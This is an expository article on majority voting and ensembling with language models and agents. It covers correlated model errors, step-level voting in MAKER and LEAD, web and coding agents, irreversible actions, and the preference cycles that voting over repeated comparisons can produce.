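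*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, so choosing the most accurate models tends to reduce the variety in their errors.

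On 4,264 items that both GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.5 answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 on which both models were consistently wrong, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for any model, or from mistakes in the answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied models that grade other models' work and estimated that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent votes.

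Mixing models also gives weak members a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič used a search to pick the best five-model team on half of their questions, then tested it on the other half. The team scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8%. A few selected groups have done better than their best member, including the committee of four on medical questions described earlier, but that committee was chosen with hindsight.

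A simpler way to add variety is to give one model several prompts. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that assigning the samples different problem-solving strategies didn't help. Changing the prompts raised or lowered the contest score by about two points, while replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one from the same family raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

Mixing models works better when they are similarly good and err in different directions. On the Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged one estimate from each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The result was typically off by a factor of about 28, compared with about 63 for the best of the five alone. Averaging five estimates from a single model usually reduced its average error, measured in powers of ten, by less than 10%. But on 19% of the questions with plausible reference answers, all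 the models they tested erred in the same direction, so no average of their estimates could have been right.

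## Can an agent vote on actions as well as answers?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and every step has to be right, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 1,000-step task succeeds 0.004% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, an agent could make only about seven errors in every ten million steps.

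This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Many agents notice an error message and try again, so real tasks often go better than the formula predicts. Still, small gains per step matter far more in a long task than on a single question. Increasing the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.99% raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 99%.

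### Where to hold the vote

An agent can vote on each step, on a whole plan or on finished work. To vote on a step, it samples several proposals for the next action and carries out the most common one. To vote on a plan, it writes several plans, picks one and follows it. To vote on finished work, it does the task several times in separate copies of the environment and chooses among the results, such as code patches (sets of edits to a program).

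Voting on each step is the most efficient of these when the steps are easy to compare. In the task of 100 steps, an agent that keeps sampling at each step until one action is two votes ahead would need about 204 calls to the model and succeed 99% of the time. Doing the whole task nine times and voting on the results would take 900 calls. That vote would be right only about 90% of the time, even if every failed attempt ended differently, so that two matching successes were enough to win.

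Whole plans are harder to vote on because they rarely match. If an agent picks its most common option 80% of the time at each of ten steps, only 11% of its plans follow the most common option at every step.

The weakness of voting on steps is that all the proposals start from the same history. If the agent opened the wrong file earlier, every proposal is based on that file. Separate attempts can go wrong in different places, so agreement between them is better evidence that they are right. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, studied coding agents that sampled 16 proposals per step and made four full attempts per problem. A proposal's agreement with others from the same step did little to predict whether it would lead to success. On problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed, ranking attempts by their agreement with each other put a successful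 one above a failed one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Matching proposals that differ

Before counting votes, an agent has to decide which proposals are the same. Exact matching is enough for moves in a puzzle but not for web pages, where one sample may report "N/A" and another "Not found". In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model group proposals with the same meaning before the votes were counted.

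For patches, Chen and colleagues measured overlap instead of looking for identical text. If one patch changes lines a, b and c, and another changes b, c and d, they share two of the four changed lines, an overlap of 50%. The patch with the highest average overlap with the others wins. Patches often tied for first place, on 17% to 47% of problems depending on the model and its settings.

Chen and colleagues also compared patches by how the model processed them. The models they used are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. They counted two patches as similar if the model used the same sub-networks on the tokens that were hardest for it to predict. This avoids comparing text, but it requires access to the model's internals.

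If the rule for matching sampled actions is too strict, it splits the votes for one good action among several wordings, and a worse action can win. If the rule is too loose, it may count deleting one file and deleting another as the same action.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for voting on steps is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to help. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

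MAKER has three parts:

1. Each call to the model handles a single step. It receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. With k = 3, a vote can end at 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2.
3. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and samples again.

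The chance that the right answer wins a vote has a simple formula. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and all wrong samples agree, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins with r votes, the wrong one has r − k, and any such sequence of votes has probability pʳ(1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵏ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʳpʳ⁻ᵏ. Whatever r is, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win, which gives

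$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For a task of s steps, all of which have to be right, the chance of success is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

At p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so a task of a million steps succeeds about 36% of the time. With k = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the task succeeds 99% of the time. These are the chances of completing a million steps at three levels of accuracy:

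| Lead required (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 at p = 0.99 and k = 4. For the same chance of success, a task a thousand times as long needs a step error rate about a thousand times lower. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so a lead of six would be enough for a billion steps. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows as s ln s.

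The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in each vote. If each step is right with probability p, a sample of m steps is completely right with probability pᵐ, and the most common wrong version, which has one error, has a probability of at most (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. Together these two versions make up at most pᵐ⁻¹ of the samples. The rest are scattered over other wrong versions and don't help settle the vote, so each useful vote takes at least 1/pᵐ⁻¹ samples on average. At p = 0.99, that is 1.1 samples for ten steps per vote, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand.

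Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special reasoning training. The model completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error. They had chosen it by estimating how much the whole run would cost with each of several models. Reasoning models cost more per call, and their single-step error rates weren't low enough to make up for it.

The model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt included the strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could apply the same rule. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out clear instructions over a very long task, and the result is strong evidence that it can. It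 is much weaker evidence about tasks in which the agent has to decide the steps itself.

In a preliminary test on multiplication, the agents also had to plan. Some proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required to win, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This suggests that voting on plans can work, at least for problems that divide neatly into simpler ones.

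The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, which was nearly true of the Towers of Hanoi. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model made no error twice on the same step. In the full run, it did make repeated errors on some steps. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

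One step still took 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some samples treated the bottom disk of a peg as the top one, so they gave an illegal move. Two groups of samples gave this same move but different resulting positions. Exact matching counted them as separate answers, which helped the right answer by splitting the votes against it.

### Steps that most samples get wrong

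A single step with p below one half can ruin a long task, because voting then favours the wrong answer. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where n red checkers and n blue ones have to swap places along a strip with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forward. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 17 needs only 323. As in MAKER, every prompt included the strategy.

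They compared one call per step, the same method with first-to-ahead-by-3 voting, and a method of their own called LEAD. These are the percentages of runs that solved the puzzle:

| Model | n | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
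| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Voting often helped a great deal, but it failed completely in four cases. Pushkin and Abbé found that most steps had almost no errors, while a few had error rates above one half. This happened to o4-mini from n = 12 upwards and to GPT-5.2 at n = 15. Length alone wasn't the cause, because GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16. If small random errors were adding up, the longer puzzle at n = 16 should have been harder than the one at n = 15.

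Most errors came from writing down the new position rather than from choosing the wrong move. A typical mistake by o4-mini was to leave one checker out of a long row of identical ones. Many real tasks would avoid this error because software would keep track of the position. But a long task still has many chances to include a step that the model usually gets wrong.

LEAD tries to get past such steps by looking ahead. It first takes n votes on the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it asks the model for eight-step sequences, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It keeps only sequences that match the move already made, counts each one's prediction for the current step as a vote, and stops when one prediction is three votes ahead. Looking ahead helps because a mistake can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model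 may notice and correct. It also lets the model approach a hard step from an easier starting point.

As a result, LEAD uses many more tokens than voting. For o4-mini at n = 13, a solution took about 1.5 million tokens with voting and 7.0 million with LEAD. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it took about 2.1 million with voting and 43.5 million with LEAD. LEAD also can't correct a step if the first votes all agree on a wrong answer. Which steps were hard differed a good deal between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help.

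### Voting in web and coding agents

Results from less artificial tasks are mixed. Lee and colleagues tested voting on each action of a web agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that a program can check, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, which a language model judged. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
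|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 43.0 | 15.1 |

On WebArena-Lite, nearly all the benefit came from the first five proposals. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks were longer, voting made the agent worse. Each figure comes from a single run, so the first drop could be chance, but the fall from 22.6% to 15.1% is less likely to be. Lee and colleagues think that similar actions with different wording probably split the vote, even after grouping. Voting may also hurt because it makes an agent repeat its usual choice. If that choice has just failed and the page hasn't changed, a less common action might be the only way forward.

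They then replaced the vote with an arbiter, an extra call to the same model that reads the different proposals and picks one. With five proposals per step, this raised the score on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% but made little difference on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter sometimes overruled a clear majority. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened, compared with 46.9% of the rest. The arbiter may have overruled majorities more often on hard tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that overruling caused the failures.

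The best results came from using the arbiter only when the vote was close. This scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and used slightly fewer tokens than calling the arbiter every time. These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of several thresholds for what counted as close. On WebArena-Lite, the average over all thresholds was 45.6%, still above the 42.4% for a plain vote.

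For coding agents, voting on finished patches gives a modest gain. Chen and colleagues tested two gpt-oss models at three levels of reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified. A random choice among four attempts solved 44.9% of problems on average, while choosing the patch that overlapped most with the others solved 48.0%. Choosing by comparing the models' internal processing solved about as many, 48.2%. A perfect selector, which would pick a working patch whenever there was one, would have solved 60.9%, so choosing by overlap achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

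One reason is that several attempts can produce the same plausible but wrong fix, which *EGSS* (2026) calls a consensus error. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), majority voting on the same benchmark levelled off at around 39–40%, while the share of problems with at least one working patch kept rising. Running tests on each patch and using the vote only to break ties got better results.

Where there is no test, a model that reads all the candidates together may be the next best option. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that sampling in parallel improved agents' results, and that comparing all the candidates at once was the best way to choose among them. This fits the arbiter's success on web tasks. However, each full attempt may need many tool calls, so *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a trained evaluator score proposed actions during an attempt and drop weak ones early.

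### Actions that can't be undone

Hägele and colleagues doubt that combining samples can do much for agents that act in the world. They call it impractical for action loops because "state can typically not be reset". For example, an agent that has sent a payment can't return to the state before the payment and sample the action again. They add that random errors build up over a task unless something corrects them.

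The simplest reply is to vote before acting. Proposing an action changes nothing outside the model, so an agent can sample ten proposals and carry out one. MAKER and the web agents both worked this way, and neither had to reset anything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which it can always cut back to an earlier point, and the changes it has made to the world, which it may not be able to reverse. Voting on proposals only requires cutting back the context. Voting removes noise from the choice of action, which answers much of the objection. But it can't show how an action will turn out, and once the agent has carried out a wrong action, every later vote starts from the result.

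To compare outcomes, the agent needs copies of its environment. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that can save an agent's files and running programs, return to a saved point, or start several separate branches from it. For outside services that can't be copied, the system records how to undo each change, for example by storing a database's old values before altering it. Otherwise, if an agent updated a database and wrote a report about it, the system could restore only the report, and the two would conflict.

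Saving and restoring added only 1% to 3% to the time taken by system and database tasks. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. That gain came from learning from failed attempts, not from voting. Planarian gives the agent information about what went wrong before, so its later attempts aren't independent samples. For a vote, each branch would have to start with the same information as well as the same files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps notes from an abandoned branch, it may treat them as facts about the restored environment.

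Copying works well for software in a sealed container but poorly for anything that affects other people. Planarian can reverse a change to an outside service only if that service offers a way to undo it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that undoing effects such as payments and deletions was the rarest form of recovery in the systems it covered.

A third option is to simulate the outcome. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a model to predict the test results of a patch without running the code. It samples several predictions per patch, averages them and submits the patch with the highest average. Averaging reduces the noise in the predictions, but not the model's consistent errors.

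These options suit different actions. When an agent is only reading a file, a mistake usually does little harm, so extra votes aren't much use. If the agent can easily undo an action, it can try several versions and compare the results. Voting before acting is most useful for actions the agent can't undo, such as a payment or a deletion. But if most of the proposals share a mistake, the vote will probably select it, and the agent can't use a later test to correct it.

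## How can voting over one agent's own choices create a preference cycle?

Each vote described so far settled one question or one step. An agent that compares several options in pairs holds a separate vote on each pair, and the results may not form a consistent ranking, even if every run of the agent ranks the options without contradiction.

Take the three holidays from the selective integration example, and an agent that judges them on only one attribute per run. It is equally likely to pick weather, expense or culture, perhaps because the user never mentioned which mattered most. Each run then follows one of three orders:

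| Attribute used | Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Culture | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Expense | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Every run is transitive, but A beats B in two of the three orders, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. With enough votes on each pair, the agent will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a Condorcet cycle.

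### From one vote per pair to a hundred

If a fresh run decides each pair, the three choices are independent. The cycle in the table needs three results that each have probability 2/3. The opposite cycle (B over A, C over B and A over C) needs three that each have probability 1/3. The chance of one or the other is

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3+\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=\tfrac{8}{27}+\tfrac{1}{27}=\tfrac13$$

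With n votes on each pair, where n is odd, the 2/3 becomes Pₙ, the chance that the more common choice wins the vote. The jury formula gives P₁₁ = 0.878, so with 11 votes the chance of a cycle is 0.878³ + 0.122³, or about 68%. With 101 votes, P₁₀₁ is 0.9997 and the chance of a cycle is 99.9%.

A single run that decides all three pairs never produces a cycle, because its answers all follow one order. Voting over several such runs can still create one. With three runs, if at least two follow the same order, they win every vote and the result is that order. If all three follow different orders, the result is a cycle. This happens in 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations, or 22% of the time. With 11 runs, a cycle appears whenever no order has a majority of the runs, which happens 63% of the time.

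The cycle persists even if the three orders aren't equally common, as long as each accounts for less than half of the runs. Option A loses to B only if more than half of the runs follow the order B, C, A, and the same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Random errors don't remove the cycle either. If the orders were equally common and half of all answers were coin tosses, each majority would shrink from 67% to 58%, and the vote would need more runs to converge on the same cycle.

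Voting also makes this agent easier to exploit with a money pump that charges a small fee for each swap around the cycle. Suppose the agent considers each offer separately. If it decides on each offer with one run, it pays all three fees about 30% of the time. If it takes 101 votes on each offer, it pays all three 99.9% of the time.

A vote can choose a worse holiday over a better one. The three holidays had equal totals, but adding one point to each of A's scores would make A the best overall. This wouldn't change any of the three orders, so a vote would still choose C over A.

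### Noise around a single ranking

Other agents have one ranking and make random errors around it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of such choices, gives each option a score λ and sets the chance of choosing A over B at

$$P_{AB}=\frac{e^{\lambda_A}}{e^{\lambda_A}+e^{\lambda_B}}$$

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Those are odds of 7 to 3. In this model the odds multiply along the ranking, so the odds of A over C are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. With one run per pair, the chance of a cycle is

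$$0.70\times0.70\times0.16+0.30\times0.30\times0.84\approx0.15$$

Voting has opposite effects on the two agents. These are the chances that a set of three votes forms a cycle:

| Votes per pair | Three orders, equally likely | Noise around one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 11 | 68% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A single pass through the three pairs can't distinguish the agents, since either may produce a cycle or an order.

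Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that the second agent's result is general. Suppose every option has a fixed value, no two values are equal, and each comparison adds independent noise from the same distribution to both values. The difference between the two noise terms is then equally likely to favour either option, so the option with the higher value wins more than half the time. The majority choices then follow the order of the values.

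Researchers often assume that language models vary in this way. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, arguing that a mixture of several orders often describes the models' choices better.

### When the votes form an order

An agent's majority relation is the set of choices it makes more than half the time. Voting reveals this relation but can't change it, so the votes converge to a ranking only if the majority relation is already a ranking.

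The condition for that is weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must also beat C at least half the time. The noisy agent satisfies it, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.84. The holiday agent fails because it chooses A over B and B over C two times in three, but A over C only one time in three. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), point out that if the chooser must pick one option from each pair, weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the majority choices are transitive.

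With three options, the three pairwise votes can come out in eight ways, of which six are orders and two are cycles. With five options, there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible results, of which only 120 are orders. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three options is enough to detect a cycle. They also prove that a scoring rule can reproduce a set of majority preferences only if there is no cycle. No scores could reproduce the holiday agent's preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

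A cycle violates the condition however small its majorities are, although a cycle with 51% majorities would take far more votes to establish than one with 99% majorities.

### The triangle inequality

An agent whose runs each follow some transitive order can't produce every possible set of frequencies. An order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. It can therefore agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A". Averaging over all the runs gives

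$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}+P_{CA}\le 2$$

This is the triangle inequality, which psychologists usually write as P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1. The two forms are equivalent because P_CA = 1 − P_AC.

A three-way majority cycle needs each of the three probabilities to exceed 1/2, so their sum must exceed 1.5. Mixtures of transitive orders can produce such cycles, but the triangle inequality limits their sum to 2. The holiday agent reaches this limit, with three probabilities of 2/3. If all three majorities in a cycle are above 2/3, the cycle can't come purely from switching between transitive orders.

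Regenwetter and his co-authors illustrate the inequality with two dissertation advisers. Jim regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on each of three days.

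Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages. If A is above B 90% of the time and B is above C 90% of the time, both are true at least 80% of the time, so A must be above C at least that often. According to the paper, only Bob's adviser gives reason to doubt their rationality. This conclusion is too hasty, because a person with a fixed ranking who slipped on 10%, 10% and 30% of the choices would produce the same figures.

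Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are separate conditions, since each of the two advisers meets one and fails the other. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) adds that with up to five options, any frequencies that satisfy all the triangle inequalities could come from some mixture of orders. With more options, the frequencies must also meet further conditions.

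An agent can satisfy the triangle inequality without switching between orders. The selective integration model with late noise chose each step of its cycle about 62% of the time, for a sum of 1.86, which satisfies the inequality. Its cycle comes from how it weighs each pair, not from changes in its ranking.

### Criteria as voters

In the thirteenth century, the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull noticed that majority votes in church elections could contradict each other. Condorcet rediscovered the problem and published it with his jury theorem. His voters were separate people, each with a consistent ranking.

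The mathematician Kenneth May applied the idea to one person. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options on several criteria can be expected to form cycles. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
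| Beauty | Y | Z | X |
| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

Seventeen of the 62 students chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as they would if they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. If the students had chosen at random, one in eight, or about eight students, would have produced this cycle, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment was informal and the choices were imaginary.

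Voting by criteria can also produce cycles among AI models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on accuracy, speed, length of output and other measures, and let each measure vote on which of two models was better. In 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. Because the search covered all 20 possible sets of three measures and many combinations of models, the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison contains one. A leaderboard with one score per model can't represent a cycle. For this reason, *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying a set of winning agents instead of a single ranking.

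May's students and the holiday agent produce the same cycle in different ways. If May was right, each student considered all three criteria in every choice. An agent that did this would repeat the cycle on every run. The holiday agent uses only one criterion per run, so the cycle appears reliably only when a vote combines the runs.

### Nontransitive dice

A cycle can also arise when an agent has no competing criteria and simply makes noisy estimates. Suppose it estimates the value of both options afresh each time it compares them and picks the higher number:

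| Option | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 on a third of runs, 1 on the rest | 2 |
| B | 3 on two thirds of runs, 0 on the rest | 2 |
| C | 2 on every run | 2 |

Option A beats B when A's estimate is 4, or when A's is 1 and B's is 0, so its chance of winning is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Voting on pairs therefore leads to a cycle, while averaging the estimates would give a three-way tie. A cycle appears 8 times in 27 (about 30%) with one comparison per pair, and about 87% of the time with 101. The main obstacle to a cycle is that A's majority over B is narrow and often needs more votes to emerge.

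This example comes from Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*. The general paradox dates from a 1959 paper by Steinhaus and Trybula, as Butler and Pogrebna (2018) explain in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. Its best-known form is a set of four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron:

- Die A has four 4s and two 0s.
- Die B has six 3s.
- Die C has two 6s and four 2s.
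- Die D has three 5s and three 1s.

Die A beats B two times in three, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all with the same probability.

The dice are consistent with Makhijani and Ugander's proof because the noise has a different distribution for each option. A difference in the amount of noise isn't enough to create a cycle, because if each option's estimates were spread symmetrically around its average, the option with the higher average would still win most comparisons. At least some of the noise has to be lopsided, like that of option A, which usually gets a low estimate and occasionally a very high one.

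The dice are a special case of a mixture of orders. Each roll of all the dice puts them in an order, so no single roll contains a cycle, and the triangle inequality applies to them too. Because the dice are independent, the weakest majority in a cycle of three can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, compared with 67% for mixtures in general.

### How likely is a cycle?

The holiday agent is the worst case for an agent that uses one run per pair. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no mixture of transitive orders can produce a cycle more than one time in three. Let s be the sum of the probabilities of the three steps in a cycle. The triangle inequality, applied in both directions, keeps s between 1 and 2. For a given s, the product of the three probabilities is greatest when they are equal, so

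$$P(\text{cycle})\le\left(\frac{s}{3}\right)^3+\left(\frac{3-s}{3}\right)^3$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, one third, at s = 1 and s = 2. For independent estimates, like those in the dice example, the limit is 8/27. It falls to one quarter if the chooser carries the latest estimate from each comparison to the next. Separate runs carry nothing over, so they restrict cycles the least.

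Rubinstein and Segal conclude from these low limits that an agent can have no fixed ranking and still show few cycles. But the limits apply only when the agent compares each pair once. Voting over repeated comparisons can raise the chance of a cycle from one third to nearly one.

A worst case doesn't show how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues randomly divided a population among the six possible orders of three options, with every division equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. The same figure applies to an agent that divides its runs among the orders, if it takes enough votes. But the figure depends heavily on which divisions are assumed to be likely. It is 25% if the agent uses only the three orders in the holiday example and every division among those three is equally likely.

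The number of votes can also affect the chance of a cycle when options are close. Suppose three samples each rank three options at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 12 (5.6%) produce a cycle. With many samples, the chance rises to about 8.8%. If separate runs decide each pair, the chance is 25% for any odd number of votes, because each pair's majority is equally likely to go either way and two of the eight possible results are cycles. An indifferent agent can therefore appear to have a cycle after any number of votes, and repeating the votes may give a different result.

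Longer lists make cycles more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three voters each rank n options at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the majority choices is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They prove a similar result for the Luce model, in which some options are more popular than others. Each voter in that model builds a ranking from the top, picking every next option with a probability proportional to its weight.

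The result for the Luce model is less worrying for an agent that can take many votes. In that model, the chance that one option ranks above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights (the Bradley–Terry formula). If the weights differ, the majority relation is therefore an order, and enough votes will recover it. The cycles come from having too few voters for so many options. The theorem is a reason not to rank a long list from a handful of samples, but it doesn't imply that most agents have cycles that voting would make permanent.

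### Votes on linked judgments

The same problem can affect judgments that have nothing to do with preferences. Suppose a customer is due a refund only if the parcel arrived damaged (P) and the customer reported it in time (Q). Three runs of the refund agent reach these conclusions:

| | P: damaged | Q: reported in time | P and Q: refund due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
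| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers within each run are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. By majority, both conditions for a refund are met, but the refund is denied. If these three sets of answers were equally likely on every run, adding more runs to the vote would make the contradiction more likely.

If a share p of runs accepts P and a share q accepts Q, a share of at least p + q − 1 must accept both. In the example, that minimum is one third, which is too few to win the vote. If more than 75% of runs accept each condition, more than half must accept both, so this contradiction can't occur.

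The triangle inequality applies the same rule to preferences. Let P be "A is better than B" and Q be "B is better than C". Anyone who accepts both must also accept "A is better than C", so the share accepting that conclusion is again at least p + q − 1. A preference cycle appears when majorities accept P and Q but a majority rejects "A is better than C".

Whether the customer gets a refund can therefore depend on whether the agent's runs vote on the two conditions or on the refund itself. Suppose both conditions are true, and each run judges each one correctly with probability 2/3, independently of the other. As the number of runs grows, the majority vote on each condition converges on the right answer, so the agent grants the refund. But a single run gets both conditions right only 4/9 of the time, so a vote on the refund itself converges on refusing it. Voting on the conditions loses this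 advantage if most runs are wrong about one of them.

The gap can be much wider with more than two statements. Suppose ten runs each check the same ten claims in a report, and each run rejects a different claim. Every claim wins nine to one, so the agent accepts the whole report, although none of its ten runs did.

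## Do people and language models show such cycles when asked repeatedly?

Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether people's repeated choices form real cycles. The question is hard to settle, for people and AI agents alike, because a cycle in the majority choices could come from a shifting ranking, random error, or preferences that really are cyclic.

### Tversky's gambles

The dispute began when the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles. In a later replication, Regenwetter and colleagues used these modern equivalents:

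| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

The chance of winning differs by only 1/24 between neighbouring gambles. Tversky argued that some people ignore this difference and take the larger prize, so they prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference between a and e is too large to ignore, so they prefer e to a, which completes a cycle.

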